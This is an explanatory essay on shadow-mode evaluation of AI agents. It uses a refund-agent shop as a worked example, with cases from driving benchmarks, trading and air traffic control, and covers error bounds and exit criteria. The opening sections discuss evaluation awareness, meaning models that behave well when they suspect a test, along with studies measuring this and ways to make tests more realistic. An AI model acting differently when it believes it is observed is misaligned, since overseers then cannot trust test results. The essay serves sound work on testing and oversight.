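A serious objection to shadow mode is that a model might follow the owner's wishes only when it believes its actions have no effect. In a shadow run, that belief is correct. If the model notices this every time, its log will show no more departures from those wishes than a trustworthy agent's, and the owner can't use the run to tell the two apart.

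The same problem occurs in a milder form if the agent only sometimes recognizes that it is in a shadow run. Suppose it would misbehave on 1% of live requests, but in shadow mode it recognizes the test on 90% of requests and behaves well on those.

```
misbehaviour in the shadow log    10,000 × 10% × 1% =  10 cases
misbehaviour in live use          10,000 × 1%       = 100 cases
```

The shop would find the problem but think it was a tenth of its true size. This could happen without any scheming by the model, because an agent trained on many tests might have learned to be more careful when a situation looks like a test. An agent could instead check less thoroughly because it has concluded that no money is at stake.

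Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test, but it isn't strong. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, 24% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% otherwise. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, since a blatantly dangerous request might both arouse suspicion and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but went ahead anyway. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

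The most direct answer to the objection is to make the replies the agent receives more realistic, so that it has less to notice. Researchers measure realism with a "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a model picks the test transcript as more realistic than a genuine one, much like the score from OpenAI's discriminator. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by supplying real system prompts, tool definitions and code. How often models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly, which is mild evidence that the less realistic tests hadn't missed much cheating.

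Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target model criticise each simulated step and suggest how to make it more lifelike. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5, partly because making a scenario more realistic also changed what happened in it.

Those researchers had to imitate a deployment, whereas a shadow run already uses the real prompts, tools and requests. The shop mainly has to fix the differences its own barrier introduces. It can use an overlay to show the agent its refunds, and give stub responses realistic numbers and delays. It can then test whether a detector can tell shadow logs from logs of real tool use. If the detector succeeds, its output will often show what gave the test away, but a failure proves less, as with OpenAI's discriminator.

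**Before and after release.** If an agent behaves well only in shadow mode, its behaviour should get worse once it can act. OpenAI's method compares behaviour before and after each release by applying the same grading to both. During a canary release, the shop could make the comparison more precise by randomly splitting small refund requests into two halves. The agent can issue real refunds in one half and stays in shadow mode in the other, where a clerk decides. If the agent tries to avoid approval in 2 of 1,000 shadow cases and 12 of 1,000 live ones, the suppression layer has probably changed its behaviour. The cause might be evaluation awareness or a faulty stub, but in either case the shop should stop trusting the shadow figures.

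The comparison detects the problem only after the agent has done some real harm. It would also miss an agent that behaved well on small refunds and badly on large ones. Continuing the same checks as the limits rise would help, but they could still miss very rare failures.

**Limits that don't depend on behaviour.** Like the suppression layer, a limit outside the agent works whether or not the agent recognises the test. The payment service could add up all payments for the same order and reject any payment that takes the total over $200, unless it comes with a senior employee's key. The agent then couldn't make the split refund. Such limits cover only harms that someone has foreseen, so the shop also needs to cap the agent's total daily payouts at an amount it can afford to lose.

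## Why stopped decisions cannot show their own consequences

Even if the agent behaves the same in the shadow run as in live use and every stub response is perfect, the log can still be misleading, because the agent's decisions never affect what happens next.

Suppose a customer writes on Monday that her new lamp doesn't work. The agent proposes asking for a photo, but the clerk asks whether she has tried another bulb. On Tuesday she writes that a new bulb fixed it, and the agent proposes closing the case. Both proposals in the log are reasonable, but the second looks good because the clerk's first decision was better than the agent's. In live use, the agent would have asked for the photo, the customer would have sent a picture of an undamaged lamp, and the agent might have refunded a lamp that only needed a bulb.

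Engineers call shadow mode an open-loop test because, unlike in a closed-loop test, the candidate's decisions don't affect the events it sees next. An overlay closes a small part of the loop by showing the candidate the refund it decided to issue, but it can't produce a customer's reply to an email that was never sent.

This problem matters more when one decision affects later ones. Most refund requests come from different customers, so a mistake on one rarely changes the next. The problem is more serious in a dispute that takes ten emails, and worse still for a car, where every movement of the wheel changes the software's input a moment later.

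### How small errors can grow

Suppose a steering model would move a car 5 cm too far to the right every second. In a shadow run, a human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so after 20 seconds the log contains 20 errors of 5 cm each. If the model had been steering, the car would be a metre off centre and perhaps over the line.

The model might also be unable to recover from its own errors. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that a model trained on human driving learns how people respond to situations that people have caused, but once it drives, it has to respond to situations it has caused itself. If the human drivers always stayed near the centre of the lane, their recordings contain no examples of recovering from the edge.

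Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a program that imitates an expert:

```
extra cost ≤ T² × ε
```

T is the number of steps in the task. ε is the probability that the program chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the steps and measured in the situations the expert reaches. The extra cost is how much worse the program does than the expert when it acts alone, with each step costing between 0 and 1.

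For a task with 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the calculation is:

```
expected errors, if they do not compound     20 × 0.01  = 0.2
most steps that one error can ruin           20
upper bound on the extra cost                0.2 × 20   = 4
```

The bound of 4 is a worst case, reached only if all the risk falls on the first step, with a 20% chance of an error there and none later. If the risk is 1% at every step and the first error ruins that step and all later ones, the expected extra cost is about 2. If the program always recovers within three steps, the extra cost is at most about 0.6. The actual extra cost therefore depends mostly on how well the program recovers.

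In a shadow run, ε is the rate at which the candidate disagrees with the incumbent, so the bound applies even to a candidate that wasn't trained to imitate anyone. High agreement rates are therefore less reassuring for long tasks. If the refund agent disagreed with clerks on 6% of the steps in a 20-step dispute, the bound would be 24. But the dispute's total cost can't exceed 20, so 94% agreement guarantees nothing about how the agent would handle it alone.

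The bound also compares the candidate only with the incumbent, who may be wrong. An agent that asks about the bulb when the clerk doesn't could save a week of emails, but the shadow run would not show this benefit either.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods that gradually shift control of decisions from the expert to the program, and tested them on a 3D racing game and Mario Bros. The program begins to encounter the results of its own choices while the expert still makes most of the decisions. This can't happen in a shadow run, because the incumbent makes every decision that takes effect.

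The shop can test recovery separately, though. Tampuu and colleagues describe driving researchers who add small disturbances to a human driver's steering, so that the car drifts and they can record how the driver corrects it. They warn that this may be too dangerous on real roads, but the shop can do something similar with copies of old cases. An engineer could take 100 disputes, add a plausible agent mistake to each, such as promising a refund to the wrong card, and count how many the agent corrects. If it corrects only 30, the shop should worry about long disputes even if the agent makes few mistakes in the shadow log. The test covers only the kinds of mistakes the engineer thought to add.

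### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Driving research has some of the best evidence on how much an open-loop test can miss, because researchers can score a driving system on recordings and then let it drive in a simulator.

The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the path the system plans and the path the human driver took. A plan can score well by staying within 20 cm of the human's path even if it hits a cyclist, and score badly for passing the cyclist safely on the side the human didn't use. Guan, Liu and colleagues (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026) write that these distances often fail to measure collisions, progress along the route or recovery from the system's own mistakes. Their survey describes a shift towards closed-loop simulation and scores that measure the quality of the plan more directly.

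*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two early warnings about open-loop scores. In the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, a competition for driving software, the system ranked first in open loop drove poorly in closed loop. A year later, Li and colleagues showed that a simple neural network could match the best open-loop results on a widely used set of recordings. Its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, so it had no information about other cars, pedestrians or the road.

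Wang and colleagues then compared published results from two newer benchmarks. NAVSIM is open loop and scores a single four-second plan, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the plan is. In Bench2Drive, which is closed loop, the system drives 220 short routes in a simulator, and other road users react to it. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70.

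NAVSIM's score replaces distance with checks on safety and progress:

```
score = no collision × stays on the road
        × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12
```

A plan that causes a collision can score zero however comfortable it is, much as a crash can end a real journey.

The study found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the benchmarks for the eight systems with both scores. A rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

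| System | NAVSIM score (open loop) | Bench2Drive driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 |

For the older distance measure, Wang and colleagues used seven systems and reported a correlation of −0.36, although the figures they print give about −0.14. If the measure works, the correlation should be negative, because a smaller distance should go with better driving. Neither value is statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. But seven systems are too few to show that distance is useless. Even for the reported −0.36, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.54, which includes a strong negative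 correlation.

The 0.90 correlation calls for the same caution, because with eight systems a rough 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98. It is good evidence that the safety-aware score is related to closed-loop driving, but the relationship could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. The two benchmarks put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order, but many of those pairs were easy to order because the weakest systems were far behind. Among the five best systems in the table, the correlation is only 0.6. Most teams are choosing between good candidates by the time they run a shadow test, so the open-loop score would help them less than the 0.90 suggests.

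Two runs of the same system on Bench2Drive can also differ by about five points. SparseDriveV2 beat DriveSuprim by about six, so its lead could be partly due to chance. The systems used different sensors and neural networks, and the closed-loop result came from a simulator, where the other drivers are models of people.

The most interesting exception, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That is hard to reconcile with their data, because the Bench2Drive rules they used report slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Their explanation is plausible in general, since a car that waits for a large gap in traffic may wait forever. SafeDrive may have got stuck behind other vehicles, but the paper does not report how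 often this happened.

The study's more general point, that small errors can compound over time, is convincing. A system that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses perhaps 2% of its progress score. Driving that way for several minutes could make the car miss a green light, wait through a red one and run out of time. The study offers this "snowball effect" only as a possible explanation for the remaining gap between the benchmarks and doesn't test it.

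In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected models that predict the movements of other road users to software that plans the car's path. More accurate open-loop predictions did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. One reason is that a model in an open-loop competition makes a single prediction per scene, while a moving car needs a new one many times a second. If the model keeps switching between predicting that a cyclist will turn and that they will go straight, the car may brake and accelerate repeatedly, even though the predictions are accurate on average.

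This evidence suggests that the refund shop should check proposals for harm and progress rather than for how closely they match the clerk's wording. An email may solve the problem even if every sentence differs from the clerk's, and may fail to solve it even if only the refund amount differs.

### Simulating onward from the point of divergence

A shadow run can use simulation to recover some of the missing consequences. When the candidate and incumbent choose differently, the software copies the situation at that moment and simulates what would happen under the candidate's choice, while the real operation continues with the incumbent's. For example, if a human driver stays in the lane but the candidate would move left, the software simulates the move and checks whether the car would hit anything over the next few seconds.

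The simulation has to include the other road users, and their recorded movements are a reaction to what the human driver did.

| Test | Does the car follow the candidate's decisions? | Do other road users react to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run alone | No | No |
| Simulation with recorded road users | Yes | No |
| Simulation with modelled road users | Yes | Yes, but only as the model predicts |
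| Real driving | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the candidate would move a car travelling at 15 metres per second into the next lane, 10 metres in front of a van travelling at 20. If the van repeats its recorded movement, it closes the gap by 5 metres every second and hits the car after two seconds. If the van driver reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the van slows to the car's speed with almost 3 metres to spare. If the driver takes longer than about 1.6 seconds to react, they collide. Whether the simulation shows a collision therefore depends on an assumption about the van driver.

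Using recorded road users can make the candidate look worse than it is, as in this example, or better. Wang and colleagues point out that a driver who has been cut off may brake suddenly or swerve and cause a collision that the recording doesn't contain. A cautious candidate can also look too good, because it may never have to negotiate heavy traffic in the simulation.

Modelled road users can react, but each model has its own assumptions. The nuPlan simulator that Bouzidi and colleagues used can replay recorded traffic or control it with a standard driver model. They chose the recordings so that every predictor would face the same traffic. This is reasonable for comparing predictors, but their "closed-loop" test was only partly closed, because the car's decisions affected its own position but not the behaviour of other road users.

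The team can check its model of how other people behave against the incumbent's decisions. After a human driver changes lanes, the software can simulate the next five seconds from that point and compare the van's simulated movement with its real movement. If the model is wrong here, it shouldn't be trusted on the candidate's lane changes. Even if it is right, it may fail in the cases the team most wants to simulate, where the candidate leaves smaller gaps than any human driver would.

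The shop could use a language model to simulate the customer, as Lim and Neo did for users of coding agents. It could test the model by giving it the clerk's real email and comparing the simulated reply with what the customer wrote. Suppose the simulated reply is close enough 95% of the time. If errors are independent, every reply in a five-reply simulation will be close enough 77% of the time, but in a 20-reply simulation only 36% of the time. Simulating one or two replies is therefore more reliable than simulating a whole dispute, but it will miss consequences that take longer to appear, like the missed green light in the driving example.

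### When other people react

Simulating a single case also misses changes in which cases arrive. Even if the shop learned what would have happened had its clerks approved each refund they declined, its data would still come from customers dealing with clerks. Customers might request different refunds if software made the decisions.

Suppose the agent would pay claims under $50 without a photo, while the clerks always ask for one. In the shadow run, 100 such claims arrive each day and 2 are false. The shop accepts that loss and lets the agent act. Then someone posts on a forum that the shop no longer asks for photos, and the number of false claims doubles every week. After four weeks, there are 32 false claims a day and 98 honest ones, so about a quarter are false. The 2% rate from the shadow run was accurate only until customers could learn from the agent's decisions.

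Fraudsters can also learn from refusals. An agent that rejects photos copied from the internet might catch most false claims in a shadow run, because nobody has had a reason to avoid that check. Once the refusals are real, fraudsters can try different photos until one works. A canary release may be too small to cause this change in behavior, since at ten decisions a day fraudsters could take months to notice a pattern.

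A trading agent's real orders change the price it pays. Suppose the agent proposes buying 1,000 shares when only 300 are on offer at the lowest asking price of $10.00. Another 300 are available at $10.05 and 400 at $10.10.

```
cost in a simple shadow log    1,000 × $10.00                            = $10,000
cost of the real order         300 × $10.00 + 300 × $10.05 + 400 × $10.10 = $10,055
```

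If the agent expects to make $40 on the trade, the log shows a profit, but the real order would have lost $15. The team can correct for this part of the error by saving the full list of offers with each proposal. It still won't know how other traders would have responded to a large order, for example by raising their prices before the agent's next purchase.

The clerks work as usual during the shadow run, but they may check less once the agent's proposals reach them. A silent trial in the Kenyan clinics could have counted the language model's harmful recommendations, but it couldn't have shown how many would end up in the clinicians' notes.

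The incumbent's work may also be improving the agent's inputs. A clerk who phones a customer might write "box arrived empty, courier confirmed" in the order record, and the agent reads that note when the customer writes again. Other clerks correct mistyped order numbers before anyone else opens the case. If the shop gives all the refunds to the agent and moves the clerks to other jobs, the notes and corrections stop. The agent then has less information than it had in the shadow run, even though its software hasn't changed. The shop can test in advance whether the agent depends on the clerks' notes and corrections by deleting them from a copy of each case and running the agent again.

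**Other agents.** Two automated systems that each behave sensibly alone can behave badly together. Suppose the shop also tests an agent that prices a lamp 20% above a rival's, because customers will pay more for better service. The rival's software always charges 2% less than the shop. During the shadow run, staff keep the price at $50, so the rival charges $49 and the agent proposes $58.80 every day.

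| | Agent's price on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | $58.80 | $58.80 | $58.80 | $58.80 |
| Live use | $58.80 | $69.15 | $81.32 | $252.95 |

In live use, the rival responds to $58.80 by charging $57.62, so the agent raises its price the next day, and so on. No single decision in the log looks wrong. More days of the same shadow run wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rival would still be responding to the staff's price. A closed-loop simulation would reveal it within a few simulated days if someone had worked out how the rival sets its prices. The shop could also set a maximum price outside the agent, which would limit the damage from rivals whose software the shop doesn't understand.

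### Slowing real flights over France

In air traffic control, for example, some effects depend on actions being carried out. When too many aircraft approach an airport at once, controllers make some of them circle (holding) or take a longer path (vectoring). Asking aircraft to slow down much earlier should shorten the queue and save fuel.

Aviation Today (2017) reports on French trials of this idea in SESAR's xStream project. Between 25 July and 28 August, 200 flights from all airlines were instructed to slow down from north of Bordeaux and Lyon, almost twice as far out as arrival managers normally intervened. SESAR said the first results showed "a strong decrease in vectoring and holding time" compared with a similar period of runway works in 2016. Controllers and airspace users also gave positive feedback.

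A shadow run could have checked part of this. Suppose ten aircraft are due at 10:00 and the runway can take one every two minutes, so the last has to wait 18 minutes. A tool in shadow mode could propose that the last aircraft slow down to arrive 18 minutes later, with shorter delays for the others, and experts could check that each aircraft could fly that slowly. But all ten would still arrive at 10:00 and queue, so the tool's proposals for the next group of aircraft would be based on a queue it was meant to prevent. The run also couldn't show whether pilots would slow down as asked or how the extra requests would affect controllers' work.

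The live trial is fairly weak evidence of how much the method helps. SESAR compared two summers, so better weather or lighter traffic could explain part of the decrease, and the announcement of the first results doesn't include the size of that decrease. Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing the days on which controllers slow flights early and comparing the queues on those days with the queues on other days. Comparing whole days would be better than comparing individual flights, because slowing one aircraft also changes the wait for those behind it.

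## How much evidence is enough to let the system act

Only real refunds can show how customers and banks respond to the agent, so the shop eventually has to let it pay some. Suppose a ten-day shadow run covers 10,000 requests without a severe error, which the shop defines as sending money to the wrong person, paying a request twice or breaking a written limit. Before acting on this record, the shop should work out how often such errors could still happen.

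### What a clean record rules out

If the agent makes a severe error with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of getting through n requests without one is (1 − p)^n. The shop can find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = -3.00
for small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so
p = 3 / n, approximately
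```

If the system makes no severe errors in n shadow requests, the 95% upper bound on its severe error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A higher error rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. For 10,000 requests the bound is 0.03%, which still allows nine severe errors a month at 1,000 requests a day.

Only requests that could have gone wrong count towards n. Suppose 9,500 of the customers want the money back on the card they paid with, and 500 ask for it on a different card. Nearly all the risk of paying a stranger comes from those 500 requests, so the bound for them is 3/500, or 0.6%. If such requests became ten times as common, the 0.03% bound from the whole run would badly understate the risk.

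The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every error. The policy engine can check all 10,000 proposals for broken limits, but only a reviewer can judge whether a photo is forged. If reviewers examine 470 decisions and find nothing wrong, the bound on the rate of judgement errors is 3/470, or 0.64%.

The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two, so very low error rates can take a long time to establish. To show that the agent makes fewer than one severe error in 100,000 requests, the shop needs 300,000 requests without one, which takes 300 days. If a single error turns up on day 290, the run has to continue until about day 474.

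### Requests that share a cause

Suppose a courier's tracking system fails one afternoon, 200 customers write to a shop about missing parcels, and the agent handles every message correctly. All 200 correct decisions come from a single outage, and if the agent had misread the faulty tracking data, it would probably have made the same mistake 200 times. Its decisions on requests from one persistent customer, or from a group of fraudsters sharing a story, are also likely to be right or wrong together.

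Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

```
effective n = n / (1 + (m - 1) × ρ)
```

Here m is the number of requests in each group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. If the 500 requests for a different card come in 50 groups of ten and ρ is 0.3, they count as about 135 independent requests, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 2.2%. If ρ is 1, they count as 50 and the bound is about 6%. The shop rarely knows ρ, so it makes sense to calculate the bound for several values.

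To judge how well the agent handles outages, the shop should count outages. If the agent has handled three outages well, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that it mishandles the next one. A longer run would help only if it included more outages, so simulating some would be quicker than waiting.

### Looking harder where errors are likely

Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias.

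The shop can do this with its reviews. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests are for a different card, and reviewers have time to check 1,000 requests. A random sample would contain only about 50 requests for a different card, so they review all 500 of those and 500 of the other 9,500. They find 10 mistakes among the requests for a different card and 1 among the others.

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Mistakes found | Each reviewed request represents | Estimated mistakes |
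|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different card | 500 | 500 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Original card | 9,500 | 500 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 | | 29 |

The estimated rate is 0.29%, whereas dividing 11 by 1,000 would have given 1.1%. The shop also found ten risky mistakes to study, where a random sample would probably have found one. But its estimate for ordinary requests is less precise, because each mistake found there changes the estimated total by 19.

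Oversampling works only if the team can guess which cases are dangerous. Williams and colleagues add that it won't be enough if a new model can do things that were never needed in the old conversations. If the agent gains a tool for changing delivery addresses, reweighting last month's refunds won't show how it uses that tool.

### Twenty-six quiet days

The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* illustrates how little a quiet period can establish, even with careful rules. Its 26 days without an alarm are strong evidence that the developer had fixed the star-rating fault, which would otherwise have recurred daily. But false alarms in general could still occur on up to about 11% of days, or three a month.

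The quiet days put no bound on the share of faults that the monitor misses, because nobody knows how many faults there were to catch. In offline tests, the monitor caught all six old fabrications its rules were written for and none of four new kinds. Those four misses are discouraging but not conclusive, because even a monitor that caught half of all new kinds would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Of 24 past incidents in the developer's system, 16 left no trace in the text that the monitor reads.

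Before reading the shadow data, the developer set three conditions for letting the alarms affect quality scores and alert a person: no unrepaired systematic false alarm, almost no cost on quiet days, and either one confirmed catch or a clean test period. A program that never raised an alarm would have met all three. The paper argues that promoting a quiet monitor adds no noise and can be reversed by changing one setting. This is reasonable for a monitor that only reads, but a refund agent that declined every request would also never pay the wrong person. The conditions for a refund agent therefore have to require that it takes correct actions as well as avoiding harmful ones.

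The monitor's alarms went live on 25 July. It raised none in the 12 days of live use that the developer analysed, so the paper reports the share of correct alarms as undefined rather than 100%. On 18 August, a person reading one of the system's routine reports noticed two false source labels that the monitor had missed. This one observation gives more evidence about missed faults than all the earlier days without alarms.

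### Exit criteria fixed in advance

A shop that decides when to stop after looking at the results can easily mislead itself. Suppose it waits for any 3,000 requests in a row without a severe error, because 3/3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.1%. An agent whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would produce such a streak after about 19,000 requests on average, or 19 days, so a shop that ignores the errors before the streak will eventually promote the agent just by waiting.

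The shop should therefore write down its exit criteria before the run starts and count every error made by the version under test. For the refund agent, they might be:

| Criterion | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| At least 3,000 decided requests of each type the agent will handle | Thousands of easy requests hiding a few hard ones |
| No severe errors in any of those types | A good average making up for a payment to a stranger |
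| No more mistakes than staff in a reviewed sample, counting unclear cases against the agent | Treating doubtful decisions as correct |
| Review of every request that only the agent would have paid | Missing outcomes that favour the agent |
| A proposal for at least 99% of the requests it should handle | The agent looking accurate because it skips difficult cases |

The last criterion follows advice in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI for running online services (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They recommend reporting both the cases a system attempted and those it was eligible to attempt, because a system can appear more accurate by passing hard cases to people.

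Someone other than the engineer who built the agent should decide whether it has passed. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends that subject experts and business owners review high-risk changes. It warns against both sending every small edit to a slow committee and approving more autonomy without expert scrutiny.

A shadow run tests one version of the agent with particular tools and data, so later changes can invalidate its evidence. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping a version history of prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. If one of these changes, the team has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

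| Change | Evidence the shop needs again |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything about the agent's decisions |
| New prompt | Everything, but replay can show where decisions have changed |
| New or altered tool | Requests in which the agent might use the tool |
| New data, such as a different courier's tracking feed | Requests that depend on that data |

Replay makes prompt changes easier to test. The shop can run the 10,000 saved requests through the new version and review those whose decisions changed. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the shop should also rerun the old version for comparison. If 30 decisions change with the old prompt and 90 with the new one, the new prompt probably accounts for about 60 of the changes. The shop should still do a short shadow run afterward, because replay uses old data.

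A supplier may also change a model or tool without renaming it. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes adding artificial cases with known correct behaviour to a small share of live traffic. If the agent suddenly uses the wrong tool on one of these cases, the operator knows something has changed.

### Short runs and long runs

One reason to keep the run short is that the shop pays for the agent's model and the clerks' wages at the same time, and reviewers have to keep checking disagreements. Doubling the length of a clean run halves the bound, so the first ten days lower it to 0.03%, the next ten to 0.015%, and a further twenty to 0.0075%. If the agent is better than the staff, a longer run also means that honest customers continue to wait or are wrongly refused.

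Evidence also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, and they suggest that recent conversations may give better forecasts. Changes to OpenAI's own instructions during those periods may explain some of the variation. The four models in their study came out within eight months, so a 300-day shadow run begun when the first was released would have ended after the fourth came out.

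However, a short run leaves some things untested. A test in June contains no Christmas returns, and banks may take weeks to report disputed payments. The shop's $300 cap covers 30 days, so for the first 30 days of a run, the ledger of proposed refunds still includes payments that clerks made before the run began. Williams and colleagues likewise initially chose conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects.

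For this shop, 30 days is a sensible minimum. After that, each type of request should leave shadow mode when it meets its own criteria, so that common, low-risk requests don't have to wait for rare ones.

### Evidence behind agents that run online services

The survey by Zhao and colleagues covers AI agents that detect faults in online services, find their causes and sometimes repair them. It compares how much these agents do with how thoroughly researchers have tested them, and grades the evidence for each agent by the setting of its strongest test.

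| Grade | Strongest evidence | Counterpart in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | A plan for the agent |
| E1 | A benchmark or artificially created faults | Invented requests |
| E2 | Past production incidents | Replay of last month's requests |
| E3 | A user study, shadow run or deployed component | The 30-day shadow run |
| E4 | A canary release or production comparison that measures benefits and harm | Real refunds compared with those of staff |

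A separate evaluation ladder runs from fixed data through replay, sandbox and shadow mode to canary release. Shadow mode adds live incidents to what a sandbox can test, but it can't show that the agent's actions improve anything. The survey's rule is that nobody should make a claim that requires a higher level of testing than they have done.

The survey audited 22 systems based on language models. Fourteen only advise or analyse information supplied to them, and six choose what to look up but can't change anything. The other two can act without new human approval, within set limits. One of them, Nissist, carries out supported repairs from troubleshooting guides, and the main evidence for it is a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own changes, but its developers tested it only on interactive benchmarks. Neither has a controlled comparison of outcomes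 in production.

Twelve of the 22 have evidence at grade E3, though mostly for advice or investigation. The survey found only one E4 result, from Narya, an older system that predicts failures affecting virtual machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its operators compared outcomes in production over 15 months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to Narya's narrow range of actions, which made the results easier to measure.

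The audit covers published research up to August 2026 and excludes claims made only in marketing, so companies may already let agents do more than it shows. The grades describe the kind of test, not its size. A study of five incidents and a shadow run of 30,000 requests would both receive E3, although the shadow run could support a much lower error bound. The shop needs to consider both the grade and the number of relevant cases.

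### Two paths to live action

The survey and AWS's graduated-autonomy post recommend giving an agent more freedom gradually, as in GitHub's four steps from report-only mode to direct writes. They differ in the evidence they require at each step.

| | Zhao and colleagues | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Replay, then shadow mode with read access | Reading and listing only, whatever the test results |
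| Middle stage | Actions that a person has approved | Writes, with approval for high-risk ones |
| Evidence for more freedom | Repeated shadow and canary results | A high score over the last 50 actions |
| When to withdraw freedom | When the evidence, tools or conditions change materially | Immediately if the safety score falls below its minimum or the system detects prompt injection |

AWS's window of 50 actions is far too short to catch rare errors. Seeing no failures in 50 actions only puts an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and an agent that fails on 1% of actions has a 60% chance of completing all 50 without a failure. If the shop's 1,000 requests arrive over ten hours, the window could fill in half an hour.

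An agent can also score well despite poor accuracy, because accuracy makes up only 25% of the score. An agent with 10 out of 100 for accuracy and full marks for safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency would score 77.5, enough for AWS's "trusted" tier. It would probably lose marks elsewhere too, but only safety has a separate minimum. AWS offers its numbers as a starting template, so the shop could set stricter ones.

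Another problem is that AWS's first tier hides the tools the agent isn't allowed to use. Unlike in shadow mode, the agent can't propose refunds in this tier, so 50 good lookups are almost no evidence of how it would handle money.

AWS does recommend shadow tests in *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, which puts them at the top of four layers, above tests of single components, connections between components and complete tasks. It advises running all four after every code change. That is practical for the automated layers, but a shop that edited its prompt every day would never collect more than 1,000 live requests on one version. It could run the other three layers after each edit and save long shadow runs for the versions it hopes to release.

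AWS's rules for withdrawing a system's autonomy are more useful. It makes sense for demotion to be much faster than promotion, because a single serious event is enough to act on, while a system has to run for a long time without one before that means much. Neither source reports an experiment comparing its path with another, so the shop should treat both as informed advice.

### A decision for the refund agent

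Suppose the 30-day run is over and covers 30,000 requests. The shop applies its minimum of 3,000 requests per type and its other criteria.

| Type of request | Requests decided | Severe errors | 95% upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel, under $50, original card | 12,000 | 0 | 0.025% | Canary release |
| Damaged goods, under $50, original card | 6,000 | 0 | 0.05% | Staff, because the agent misjudged more photos than they did |
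| $50 to $200, original card | 10,491 | 2 | 0.06% | Staff until engineers fix the double payments, then a new shadow run |
| Up to $200, different card | 1,500 | 0 | 0.2% | Staff, because there are too few cases |
| Over $200 | 9 | 0 | 28% | Staff, with senior approval |

Zhao and colleagues advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Small refunds for missing parcels are frequent, at 400 a day, and easy to test because the courier's records later show whether each parcel arrived. They are not really reversible, because customers may not return the money, but the $50 limit keeps each loss small. *The Integrator Advantage* similarly recommends that an agent act alone only on narrowly defined standard cases and pass every exception to a person. It describes high-value payments as an unsuitable place to start.

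The shop starts with a random 5% of these requests, or 20 a day, so the agent can pay out no more than $1,000 a day. The payment service should enforce that limit. After 15 days without a severe error, the 300 canary cases give an upper bound of 1% on the severe error rate, far weaker than the 0.025% from the shadow run. But they test what the shadow run left out, such as real bank rejections and customers' replies to the agent's emails. If the bank rejects 2% of refunds, the agent will have handled about six rejections. At the 1% bound, severe errors would cost at most about $10 a day on average, so the shop can afford to collect this evidence. If the results are good, it can increase the share to 20% and then to all requests of this type.

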